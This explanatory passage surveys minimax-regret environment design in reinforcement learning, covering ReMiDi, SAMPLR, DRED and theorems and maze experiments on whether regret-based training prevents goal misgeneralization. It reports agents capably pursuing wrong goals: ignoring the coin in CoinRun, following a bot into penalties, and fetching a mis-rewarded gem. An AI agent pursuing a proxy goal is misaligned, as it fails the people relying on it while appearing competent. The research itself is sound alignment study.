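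Replacing regret with learnability would not fix this example, because an agent that guesses evenly succeeds half the time in each T-maze, and learnability is highest at that success rate.

### Settling the worst levels first

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective, **Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret**. It settles the agent's behavior in the worst levels and then minimizes the largest regret in the rest, as follows:

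1. Find an equilibrium of the ordinary minimax regret game, and note which levels the adversary uses.
2. Fix the policy's behavior in every situation that it can reach in those levels.
3. Play the game again with only the remaining levels. The agent may change its behavior only in situations that step 2 did not fix.
4. Repeat until the adversary has used every level.

In the example, the first round uses L and R and fixes the even guess at the fork. Only V is left for the second round. The mouse's observations in V are unlike those at the fork, so it can learn the route to the cheese, and its regret in V falls to zero.

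Suppose another maze, W, looks like the fork but has a smaller piece of cheese, worth 0.4, on the left. The even guess gives a regret of 0.2 in W. Always going left would remove this regret but raise the regret in R to 1, so the new objective leaves the regret in W at 0.2.

Beukman and colleagues prove that after each round, the policy is still a minimax regret policy, its regret in the levels already used is unchanged, and its worst regret in the remaining levels is no higher than before. The worst regret can't rise because the agent is always allowed to keep its old policy. However, the regret in the remaining levels may not reach the lowest possible value, because behavior fixed in an earlier round can prevent it.

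The final policy is also provably consistent with a **perfect Bayesian** policy. In every situation it can reach, it takes the best action for some set of beliefs about which level it is in, and it updates those beliefs correctly as it observes more.

Beukman and colleagues reject the simpler idea of applying minimax regret separately in each situation, because the agent would then ignore evidence, as the mouse with a sense of smell did. In their example of a $100 bet with a clue that is right 99% of the time, ignoring the clue raises the expected regret from $2 to $100.

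### The ReMiDi algorithm

ReMiDi, short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions, is a training method for this objective. In its full form, it trains a new policy and a new adversary in each round and combines the policies at the end. The version that Beukman and colleagues tested uses one policy and several replay buffers:

1. Run robust PLR for a fixed period, 1,000 iterations in the mazes, with true regret as the score.
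2. Start a new buffer. Whenever the generator proposes a level, repeat the agent's actions in all the levels from earlier buffers and compare what the agent would have seen.
3. Reject the proposed level if the agent's whole experience of it matches its experience of an earlier level. Otherwise, accept the level if its regret is high enough.
4. Train on the new buffer, but update the policy only from the parts of each episode that differ from the earlier levels.
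5. Start another buffer after the same period, up to a fixed number. The maze experiments used four.

### Where ReMiDi helped

The simplest test had six levels, each with one choice between two actions. When the agent could recognize every level, ordinary minimax regret training reached zero regret in all of them. Beukman and colleagues then made the levels look alike in pairs. The lowest possible worst-case regret was 1 in one pair and, according to the listed rewards, 0.175 in the other two. Ordinary training minimizes only the largest regret across all levels, so reducing regret below 1 in those two pairs did not improve its objective. It soon stopped using those four levels, while ReMiDi reached the lowest possible regret in all three pairs.

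In the maze test, half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes. Robust PLR ended up training almost entirely on these, and its agent did poorly in ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi used T-mazes in its first buffer and then excluded them, and its agent solved more of the test mazes.

Another test blindfolded the agent in half of the generated mazes by setting its observations to zero. Robust PLR again trained almost entirely on the levels with irreducible regret, which here were the blindfolded mazes. Its agent still solved many test mazes when it could see, though fewer than ReMiDi's agent did, so training on blindfolded levels had some value.

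The clearest difference appeared in a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. When the agent can see which one, the reward is 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. When the answer is hidden, the rewards are 10 and −10. Random guessing has a regret of 19.7 when the answer is hidden, while always pulling a wrong lever has a regret of only 2 when the answer is visible. Robust PLR therefore trained its agent almost entirely on levels with hidden answers, and the agent failed even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's agent always chose correctly when the answer was visible, and it did as well as Robust PLR's agent when it had to guess.

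Beukman and colleagues also trained four simulated robots to walk. In some levels, the robot instead had to guess a hidden action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The average returns for walking, over 10 training runs, were:

| | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Return-minimizing adversary | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

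Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to have high irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that stagnation had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because a single policy can often do well in every level. They also suggest that inaccurate regret estimates make the problem less severe, but this depends on the estimator. After one lucky guess in a T-maze, MaxMC gives a score of 1 if the value function correctly predicts an average return of 0. That score equals the true regret, so a trainer that uses MaxMC could stagnate in the same way.

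### What ReMiDi costs and assumes

ReMiDi has to solve several games instead of one, and in the worst case it needs as many rounds as there are levels. Beukman and colleagues avoid this by using few buffers and switching to the next one after a fixed time, without checking whether training has reached an equilibrium. Their theorems don't cover this version because they assume finitely many levels and an exact equilibrium in each round. The single network may also forget what it learned from earlier buffers, because the trainer doesn't return to them.

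The method must also determine whether an experience could have occurred in an earlier level. In a deterministic simulator, one can check this exactly by repeating the agent's actions. If the environment involves chance, Beukman and colleagues suggest training another model to estimate the probability.

An irrelevant visual difference can also make the comparison fail. A fork with blue walls looks different from a fork with gray walls, even though the agent has to make the same guess at both. If the first adversary used only gray forks, the second could use only blue ones for its whole round.

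### Later approaches to stagnation

A trainer can also reduce stagnation by making the adversary vary its choices. Beukman and colleagues agree that this would help but expect training to remain inefficient. NCC, the 2025 method from Monette and colleagues, rewards the adversary for variety. Its theoretical version also gives every level a minimum probability, so the mouse would keep getting some practice in V.

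That practice becomes rare well before the mouse has mastered V. With the entropy weight of 0.05 that Monette and colleagues used in mazes, and no minimum probability, V would make up about 6% of training when the mouse's regret there is 0.4, and about 0.3% when it is 0.25.

If the agent can find out which level it is in just before it has to act, several policies together can remove regret that no single policy can. At the fork, one policy that goes left and one that goes right are enough. Lutz and colleagues prove that choosing the best set of k policies is equivalent to splitting the levels into k groups and finding a minimax regret policy for each group.

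Other recent work keeps the original goal. Mead and colleagues (2026) describe training as an ordinary minimax regret game. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for low regret in every level and defines "mastering" a level as eliminating regret there, which no single policy can do in both L and R.

### An adversary can teach the wrong odds

Hidden information causes a second problem, even in levels that the adversary uses often. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) illustrate it with a task in which the agent passes through up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct in each level, and the agent can't tell which. Choosing correctly earns a reward of 3 for an apple and 10 for a banana.

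In deployment, the apple is correct 70% of the time. Always eating the apple earns 2.1 on average, and always eating the banana earns 3.0, so the banana is the better choice. But if the adversary made the apple correct in 90% of training levels, the agent would learn to eat the apple, because the apple would earn 2.7 on average in training and the banana only 1.0.

The problem persists at equilibrium. To minimize its worst-case regret, the agent eats the banana 77% of the time and the apple otherwise, which earns 2.79 in deployment instead of 3.0.

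Jiang and colleagues call this change in the odds **curriculum-induced covariate shift**. The shift doesn't affect the best policy if the agent can work out the relevant facts from what it has observed. A mouse that sees the whole maze should take the same route whether that maze is common or rare. This assumes that training and deployment include the same levels, even if they occur at different rates.

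The simplest correction, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, is to draw the hidden facts at their true rates and let the adversary choose everything else. In the fruit task, the correct fruit was the apple in 70% of levels, while the trainer could still choose the number of rooms. The agent learned to eat the banana and to get through more complex layouts. Domain randomization also used the true rates, but its agent had trouble getting through the rooms, and its average return leveled off at about 1. Robust PLR did worst because it kept switching which fruit was correct.

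### Practicing on ice without expecting it everywhere

Naive grounding prevents the adversary from giving the agent extra practice with rare hidden facts. Jiang and colleagues give the example of black ice in a driving game, where the car can't see the ice and can't brake or accelerate on it. If ice is as rare in training as on real roads, the car gets little practice at handling it, but if ice is far more common in training, the car may learn to drive too cautiously on ordinary roads.

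Their method, SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), separates the situations that the agent practices from the odds that it learns:

1. The trainer picks a track with high estimated regret, which may have a lot of ice, and the car starts driving on it.
2. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's exact position and motion. It then redraws the hidden ice at the true rates, updated for what the car has encountered so far.
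3. The second simulator applies the agent's action. The policy learns from the resulting reward and next state.
4. The car continues on the original track.

In the experiment, the proportion of icy road segments varied from track to track and averaged about 6%. If four of the first ten segments were icy, the probability of ice on the next one would rise to about 19%. The second simulator uses the updated probability, so the car can still learn to slow down after it hits several icy patches.

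SAMPLR tries to preserve the policy that would be best in deployment, given everything the agent has observed. This policy is the best an agent could do if it knew the true odds but not the hidden facts. Jiang and colleagues prove that, at an approximate equilibrium, the learned policy is close to this standard even in levels that are rare in deployment. Ordinary training on the deployment distribution guarantees only that it is close on average. A mouse that guesses evenly at the fork meets this standard if L and R are equally common, although its ordinary regret is 0.5.

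The average returns on the Formula 1 tracks, over 10 training runs, were:

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, about 6% on average | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did about as well as naive grounding under realistic conditions and better on icy roads. Robust PLR gave its agent less practice on ice than domain randomization did. Jiang and colleagues think this is because cars can earn higher returns on clear roads, so regret can also be higher there.

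SAMPLR needs a simulator that can return to any state and a developer who knows or can estimate the true odds. According to *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developers rarely know these odds and often can't separate the parameters that matter from the rest. Beukman and colleagues object to the assumption that training includes every level that can occur in deployment, which an adversary violates if it uses only T-mazes.

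### Is minimax regret the wrong target?

*DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) raises a broader objection. A developer usually wants the agent to do well in one kind of level, but an adversary that can use the whole simulator may train it on very different levels.

Suppose that moss grows at one branch of the fork, and in deployment this is the correct branch 95% of the time. A mouse that follows the moss succeeds 95% of the time, but its regret is 1 in any level where the moss grows at the wrong branch. If the adversary can use both kinds of level, a mouse that minimizes its maximum regret ignores the moss and chooses each branch with equal probability, so it succeeds only half the time.

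Garcin and colleagues tested a more complicated version of this in a grid world where moss tends to be near the goal and lava tends to be far from it. Their method, also called DRED, starts from 512 sample levels of the intended kind. A neural network learns the samples' common structure and generates new levels by blending pairs of samples. The agent trains mostly on the samples at first, and the share of generated levels gradually increases.

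On 2,048 new levels of the same kind, DRED's average return was 1.2 times that of the next best method. DRED also solved twice as many of the 448 unusual levels as the next best method, and three times as many levels that were nine times larger than those in training. Robust PLR and ACCEL did poorly on both the new levels and the original samples.

DRED had an advantage in this comparison because robust PLR and ACCEL didn't use the 512 samples. Garcin and colleagues also tried giving the samples to ACCEL as its starting levels, but ACCEL's edits soon moved training away from the intended kind of level. A version that used ACCEL's edits but kept enough of the original samples in training did better than every method except DRED.

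Beukman and colleagues report Garcin and colleagues' objection without disputing it. A defender of minimax regret could reply that the rule is meant for decisions under ignorance, which is how Beukman and colleagues describe the problem of transfer. That defense doesn't apply to a developer with 512 representative levels, who could still use minimax regret by restricting the adversary to suitable levels. If the moss marked the correct branch in every allowed level, the minimax regret policy would follow the moss.

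*Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post from the group behind DRED, makes a different objection. An agent that memorizes the best route through each training level has zero regret in all of them, so its policy is a minimax regret policy for the training set, but it may still fail in a new level. A policy that follows a reliable cue, such as a trail of blue tiles, may generalize better but have some regret in a training level with a shortcut.

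An agent that memorized some levels would not satisfy minimax regret over every level the simulator can produce, because it would have high regret on the others. But real training covers only a small part of that set, so memorization could satisfy a guarantee that applies only to the levels in a replay buffer.

Garcin and colleagues offer another explanation for the success of prioritized level replay, which is that it discourages memorization. They trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and tested whether a simple classifier could identify the current level from the agent's internal activity. The classifier was right 49% of the time after uniform sampling and 35% after replay based on prediction errors. Agents whose activity revealed less about the level also tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance.

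Discouraging memorization was not enough by itself, however. When Garcin and colleagues selected levels specifically to make them hard to identify, the classifier's accuracy fell to 19%, but the agents had lower test scores than those trained with any other method they compared.

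## Why should minimax regret stop an agent from learning the wrong goal?

An agent can fail in a new level even though it has all the skills it needs there. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The agent still ran capably to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

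Langosco and colleagues call this **goal misgeneralization**. The agent still acts capably in the new environment, but it earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. The training reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "run to the right" call for the same behavior when the coin is at the right end, so the reward didn't favor either goal.

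The agent still collected some coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the randomized levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and ran past it, so the small difference may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. The paper's provisional test is whether a little extra training would enable the agent to do so. If not, the paper counts the failure as one of capability.

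A capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that breaks down. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept collecting penalties it would have avoided by doing nothing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that, in such cases, methods that normally improve generalization may be ineffective or harmful. For example, an agent that plans ahead with better predictions will pursue the wrong goal more competently.

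### Which levels expose a wrong goal?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that minimax regret training should prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal, because such an agent has high regret in exactly the levels that expose the mistake. Their formal argument uses two reward functions. The true goal gives the mouse a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the **proxy goal** gives it a reward of 1 for reaching the top-left corner for the first time. In general, a proxy goal calls for nearly the same behavior as the true goal in most training levels but very different behavior in some others. The mouse trains only on the true goal.

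A level is **non-distinguishing** if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. In a **distinguishing level**, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the true goal. "Badly" means that its return falls more than a chosen amount C short of the best achievable return. The mouse's mazes fall into four groups:

| Maze | What the corner goal recommends | Type |
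|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | The shortest path to the corner, which also leads to the cheese | Non-distinguishing |
| Cheese elsewhere, with open paths to both | Going to the corner, then staying there | Distinguishing |
| Cheese elsewhere, with no path to the corner | Anything, including avoiding the cheese | Distinguishing |
| No path to the cheese | It makes no difference, because every policy earns 0 on the true goal | Non-distinguishing |

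Because of the third group, the definition requires only *some* policy to do badly. A mouse that cares only about the corner has no reason either to avoid the cheese there or to fetch it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then describe a shift from a training distribution, where a share α of levels are distinguishing, to a deployment distribution, where a larger share β are. The rest of the levels in each are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. This division leaves out any level where pursuing the proxy goal loses some true reward, but never more than C.

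### Why high average return is not enough

Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it finds a policy within a tolerance ε of the best score. Their first theorem covers training to maximize average return, where returns lie between 0 and 1. If α is at most ε, some policy within ε of the best average return in training is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, where its true return is more than βC below the best possible.

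The proof constructs such a policy:

1. In each distinguishing level, choose behavior that is optimal for the proxy goal but loses more than C on the true goal. The definition guarantees that such behavior exists.
2. In every other level, choose any behavior that is optimal for the proxy goal.
3. Combine these choices into one policy. This is possible because the policy observes the whole level and can therefore act differently in each one.
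4. In training, this policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others. Its average loss is at most α, which is no more than ε.
5. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

Suppose α is 0.01, ε is 0.02 and β is 1. For simplicity, suppose also that there is no discounting and that the mouse can always reach the cheese. A mouse that always runs to the corner and stays there earns 1 in the corner mazes and 0 in all the others. Its training average is 0.99 and the best possible is 1, so its shortfall of 0.01 is within the tolerance ε. In deployment the cheese is never in the corner, so the shortfall is 1.

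Making α larger than ε doesn't remove the problem completely. If α is 0.1, the mouse can no longer fail in all the off-corner mazes, because that would lower its average return by 0.1. But it can still fail in a fifth of them, which lowers its average return by 0.02. For example, it might always miss cheese near the right-hand wall. If the mouse is deployed only in those mazes, it again fails every time.

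### Why low worst-case regret is enough

The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in every off-corner maze. A mouse that always reaches the cheese has a maximum regret of 0, so minimax regret with a tolerance of 0.02 rules out the corner-seeking mouse, however rare off-corner mazes were in the original training distribution.

The second theorem generalizes this. Any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average return under every distribution over the allowed levels. The proof has four steps:

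1. Because the policy observes the level, a single policy can be optimal in every level. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level.
3. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the policy's average regret is at most ε under any level distribution.
4. Since one policy achieves the best return in every level, average regret equals the gap between the best average return and the policy's own. That gap is therefore at most ε.

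The proof doesn't use the proxy goal, α, β or C, so the developer doesn't need to know which wrong goals the agent might learn or which levels would expose them. The theorem also covers ordinary incompetence, since a mouse that gets lost has high regret. But the theorem assumes that training has already brought the worst-case regret down to ε, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption.

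The converse is also true. If a policy is within ε of the best average return under every possible level distribution, it is within ε of minimax regret. Those distributions include each level on its own, so the policy's regret can't exceed ε in any level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that minimax regret, or a refinement of it, is the right objective for a developer who wants to be able to find every policy that never misgeneralizes, though they accept that other training methods could find some of them. The converse also requires more than the absence of a wrong goal. A mouse that always goes for the cheese but gets lost in one unusual maze fails the condition, even though it hasn't learned the wrong goal.

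### What if the adversary is imperfect?

The second theorem assumes that the adversary finds the policy's worst levels exactly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a version for an approximate equilibrium, where the agent's average regret on the adversary's levels is within ε of the lowest possible and within δ of the highest the adversary could cause. The agent's average regret on those levels is then at most ε, and its regret on any other level is at most δ higher. Its worst-case regret, and therefore its shortfall in deployment, is at most ε + δ.

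If ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.1, the limit is 0.12, which still rules out the corner-seeking mouse. But if the adversary only picks corner mazes, the corner-seeking mouse has no regret, while the adversary could have caused a regret of 1 by moving the cheese. That makes δ equal to 1, so the limit is 1.02, which guarantees nothing. The bound is useful only if the adversary causes most of the regret it could.

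Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect adversaries to improve along with agents, because more capable AI systems should also be better at finding or constructing rare levels with high regret. The theorem doesn't depend on this prediction. Even if the prediction is correct, δ may not shrink, because a more capable agent's remaining failures may also be harder to find.

### What if the agent can't see the whole level?

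Step 1 of the proof fails if the agent can't tell which level it is in, because there may then be no single policy that is optimal in all of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that in this case the deployment shortfall is at most ε + g, where g is the lowest possible worst-case regret over all allowed levels minus the lowest possible average regret in deployment.

In the earlier example with the mazes L, R and V, the mouse had to guess where the cheese was in L and R, so its worst-case regret could not go below 0.5. In V it could see the cheese, so zero regret was possible. If deployment consists only of V, g is 0.5. With an ε of 0.02, the theorem allows a shortfall of 0.52, so the mouse could pursue the wrong goal in about half its visits to V. If deployment is an even mix of L and R, the irreducible regret is also 0.5, so g is zero and the limit is ε again.

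Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest closing this gap with a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues, which keeps reducing regret in the other levels once it can't reduce regret in the worst ones any further.

### Why doesn't maximin return protect against the wrong goal?

A mouse that ignores the cheese has a low return as well as high regret, so an adversary that minimizes return might seem to be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that it isn't. The argument rests on the level with the lowest best achievable return, which we can call m:

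1. No policy can guarantee more than m, because no policy can earn more than m in that level.
2. A policy that is optimal in every level guarantees exactly m.
3. Every policy that earns at least m in all levels is therefore a maximin policy, even if it could have earned far more in most of them.

As with maze C, a single maze with no path to the cheese makes m zero, so every policy satisfies maximin. About 18% of the randomly generated corner mazes in the mouse's simulator have no such path.

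The result depends on mazes with no path to the cheese. If the developer removed them all, the best achievable return in any maze would be at least 0.999^127, or 0.88, because no shortest path in this grid is longer than 128 moves. A maximin policy would then have to earn at least 0.88 in every maze, and the corner-seeking mouse doesn't earn that much. A maximin policy could still take long detours to nearby cheese. In practice, a developer often can't tell which levels are unsolvable, and even a solvable level may have a very low best return.

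### Can training reach the distinguishing levels?

The guarantee covers only the levels the adversary is allowed to choose. If the simulator always puts the cheese in the corner, a mouse that takes the shortest path to the corner has zero regret in every allowed maze, so minimizing the maximum regret does not train it to seek the cheese instead.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent can train in the distinguishing levels once the adversary has identified them. They don't assume that anyone knows these levels in advance. They consider the assumption reasonable because simulators and learned models of environments can now produce a very wide range of situations.

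A developer still has to decide what the simulator can vary. An adversary limited to the original CoinRun training levels could not have moved the coin. A developer who thinks of making the coin's position adjustable might also think of randomizing it. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent was much more likely to go for the coin when its position was random in just 2% of training levels. An adversary is therefore most useful when a simulator has many adjustable features and nobody knows which matter.

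For cases where no distinguishing level is available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to methods that rely on different assumptions. For example, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Nguyen, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) explores letting the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. The agent doesn't need to have trained in those situations, but it must recognize that they are unfamiliar.

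### Is the reward right in rare levels?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that distinguishing levels have a reliable reward for the true goal. They note that researchers make similar assumptions when trying to stop image classifiers and other supervised models from relying on misleading cues. They acknowledge that a reward function may be wrong in unusual cases its designer didn't foresee.

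An incorrect reward is a separate problem, often called goal misspecification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an agent can have both problems if it is trained on an imperfect goal and also generalizes badly from it.

Minimax regret could make reward errors in rare levels more harmful. Suppose a camera determines the mouse's reward, and in one maze out of 10,000 it rewards reaching a yellow gem instead of the cheese. A mouse that goes for the cheese in every maze loses only 0.0001 of average measured return, so training on average return gives it little incentive to change. But its measured regret in the gem maze is close to 1, so a regret-maximizing adversary would keep choosing that maze until the mouse learned to fetch the gem. Both theorems would still hold for the measured reward, even though the designer wanted the mouse to fetch the cheese.

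The risk is greater when the reward comes from a trained model. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show that a learned reward can have low error on its data and still produce a policy with large regret. They attribute this mainly to how the distribution of situations changes as the policy improves. They also prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low worst-case regret. An adversary that searches for unusual levels changes the distribution further, possibly in the places where the reward model had little data.

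For future work, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose methods that treat the true goal as uncertain in rare, distinguishing levels and try to encourage safe behavior despite that uncertainty.

### Is the same tolerance equally hard to reach?

The symbol ε measures different things in the two theorems. With ε at 0.02, the average-return standard lets the mouse fail completely in 2% of training mazes, while the minimax regret standard limits its regret to 0.02 in every maze. When the agent sees the whole level, any policy that meets the minimax regret standard also meets the average-return one, so minimax regret is at least as hard to achieve and usually much harder.

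It would be fairer to compare minimax regret with average-return training at tolerances that give similar protection. If 1% of training mazes are distinguishing, average-return training needs an overall tolerance of 0.0002, a hundred times smaller, to keep the average loss in those mazes to at most 0.02. Even then, the mouse could still fail in a few distinguishing mazes, because only the average loss across them is limited. The theorems don't establish whether training can reach a worst-case regret of 0.02 more easily than an average shortfall of 0.0002.

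The version with an imperfect adversary suggests why it might. In that version, the agent only has to do well on average on the levels the adversary currently supplies. If the adversary raises the share of off-corner mazes from 1% to 50%, the corner-seeking mouse loses 0.5 on average, and an ordinary tolerance of 0.02 is enough to rule it out. The mouse would also get far more practice on off-corner mazes, because a batch of 256 would contain about 128 of them instead of two or three. The difficulty is then in the adversary's task, which is to find the right levels and keep up as the policy changes.

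Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat longer training as a way to lower the tolerance, but they don't derive how the tolerance depends on training time. They also test whether extra training lets domain randomization catch up, and the next section covers those results.

### What will a network actually learn?

The first theorem proves that a policy with the wrong goal can score within ε of the best average return, but not that training will find one. The perfect mouse also meets that threshold, as does a mouse that solves the corner mazes and runs in circles in all the others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that they characterize the possibility of goal misgeneralization rather than model what a network tends to learn.

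Which of these policies the agent learns depends on chance, including the network's random starting weights, and on **inductive bias**, the tendency of a network and its learning algorithm to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the true goal, for example because it relies on simpler features or is rewarded more often.

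One of their experiments isolates this preference. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In training, "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" would have earned the same reward. The agent went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

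Inductive bias can also favor a proxy that sometimes fails during training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the cheese could lie anywhere within a region around the top-right corner. The agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large. In CoinRun, however, placing the coin randomly in a small share of training levels greatly reduced the agents' reliance on the proxy. The value of α at which average-return training becomes safe therefore depends on the task.

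The second theorem doesn't depend on inductive bias, because it applies to every policy within ε of minimax regret. Inductive bias still affects whether training reaches such a policy.

### Does low regret show what the agent's goal is?

Shah and colleagues define goals by behavior. An agent's behavior is consistent with a goal if we can view the agent as doing that task well. The agent doesn't have to represent the goal internally or want to pursue it. The minimax regret guarantee is also about behavior. It limits how much true reward the agent loses in the allowed levels, which leaves two kinds of uncertainty about what the agent has learned.

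First, an agent can keep a wrong goal if pursuing it reduces the return only slightly. Suppose the discount factor is the usual 0.999, the cheese is 10 moves away, and the mouse visits the corner on the way, which makes the trip 30 moves long. Its return falls from 0.991 to 0.971, a regret of just under 0.02. A mouse that detoured to the corner only when this added 20 moves or fewer would stay within the tolerance in every maze. It would always fetch the cheese but would still have part of the corner goal.

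Second, two goals may lead to the same behavior in every allowed level. An episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or runs out of time, so the fastest way to end an episode is to take the shortest path to the cheese. A mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that tries to end the episode as fast as possible would therefore behave identically in every maze, and both could have zero regret. They would behave differently only if a new environment offered another way to end the episode, such as an exit door. Minimax regret can't favor one goal over the other unless the simulator includes such doors.

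An agent's behavior can be hard to summarize as a single goal. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and often found no explanation for which goal they chose. Different parts of one agent can also learn different proxies. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the part that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that predicted returns had learned to value a particular location.

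## Does regret-based training prevent the wrong goal in experiments?

The guarantee against wrong goals applies only if training has made the worst-case regret low, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how close existing methods come to doing this. They trained agents on three maze tasks, each with a wrong goal that was easy to learn, and made the levels that expose that goal progressively rarer to see when each method would fail.

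### Three tasks with a tempting wrong goal

The tasks are simplified versions of ones in which Langosco and colleagues had found goal misgeneralization. The corner task is the running example from the earlier sections, and the other two use the same kind of maze.

| Task | Most training levels | Test levels | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | The cheese is in the top-left corner | The cheese is on a random square | Go to the corner |
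| Cheese on a dish | The cheese and a dish share a square | The cheese and the dish are on separate random squares | Go to the dish |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | Collect keys |

In the dish task, only the cheese earns a reward, but touching either the cheese or the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that reaches the dish first gets nothing. The cheese and dish would otherwise be interchangeable to the network, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the dish more conspicuous by marking it in six identical grids of the mouse's observation and the cheese in only one.

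The third task takes more planning. The mouse picks up any key it steps on, and opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward of 1. Grabbing keys early is a good habit when there are 3 keys and 10 chests, because the mouse needs every key. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it needs only three keys, and collecting more wastes time. With the usual discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 60 steps before the first chest lowers the return by only about 6%. The habit lowers the return substantially mainly when the mouse runs out of its 128 steps with chests still unopened.

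Distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels are also less clearly separated in this task. A mouse whose only goal is to open chests may still be right to pick up a second key on the way to the first chest, if that saves time later. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore classify these levels only by their numbers of keys and chests.

### How the comparison worked

For each task, the researchers mixed mostly non-distinguishing levels with a small share of distinguishing ones. The share ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines. They then tested every agent on distinguishing levels. Training lasted 200 million steps in the two cheese tasks and 400 million in keys and chests.

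A mouse trained with domain randomization meets about 16 off-corner mazes in the entire run when their share is 0.00001, and about 160,000 when their share is 0.1.

The researchers used domain randomization for ordinary average-return training. For regret-based training, they used robust PLR, which replays randomly generated levels with high estimated regret, and ACCEL, which also edits them. Each edit made 12 small random changes, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's start. In the main experiments, edits never moved the cheese or the dish, or changed the number of keys or chests. ACCEL therefore couldn't turn a corner maze into an off-corner one, but it could make many variants of an off-corner maze once the generator had produced one.

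Each regret-based method ran with two estimators:

- The **sampled estimator** takes the best return the mouse has ever had in a level and subtracts its current average return there. This is close to MaxMC, but it uses a measured average where MaxMC uses the value function's prediction.
- The **exact solver** computes the best achievable return. In the two cheese tasks it finds a shortest path. In keys and chests it compares 21,600 possible orders for collecting three keys and opening three chests.

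The exact solver stands in for a better estimator than developers have today, since most simulators have no such shortcut.

### What happened in each task

Agents trained with domain randomization learned the wrong goal in the corner task and in keys and chests until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. At 1%, the mouse in the corner task still didn't reliably go for the cheese, even after training on roughly 16,000 mazes with the cheese away from the corner. About 1% was enough in the dish task, and 2% was enough in the earlier CoinRun experiment by Langosco and colleagues, so the share needed varies by task.

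All four regret-based combinations handled the corner task when off-corner mazes had a share of 1%, and some still worked at smaller shares. ACCEL with the exact solver did best, avoiding the wrong goal in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Robust PLR with the sampled estimator was generally the weakest of the four, except in keys and chests, where ACCEL with that estimator did worse.

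Abdel Sadek and colleagues also recorded which levels the adversary chose. In every case except keys and chests with the sampled estimator, it chose distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them, which is how regret is supposed to help.

As the generator produced a smaller share of distinguishing levels, those levels also made up less of the adversary's selection, and most combinations eventually learned the wrong goal. An ideal adversary would have kept choosing distinguishing levels however rarely the generator produced them. At a share of 0, none of the four combinations could succeed, because neither the generator nor the edits produced a distinguishing level.

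### Why ACCEL failed with keys and chests

ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in the keys and chests environment when it used the sampled estimator. This estimator can only account for a high return that the mouse has already achieved, and the mouse rarely achieves one by luck when the maze has just three chests.

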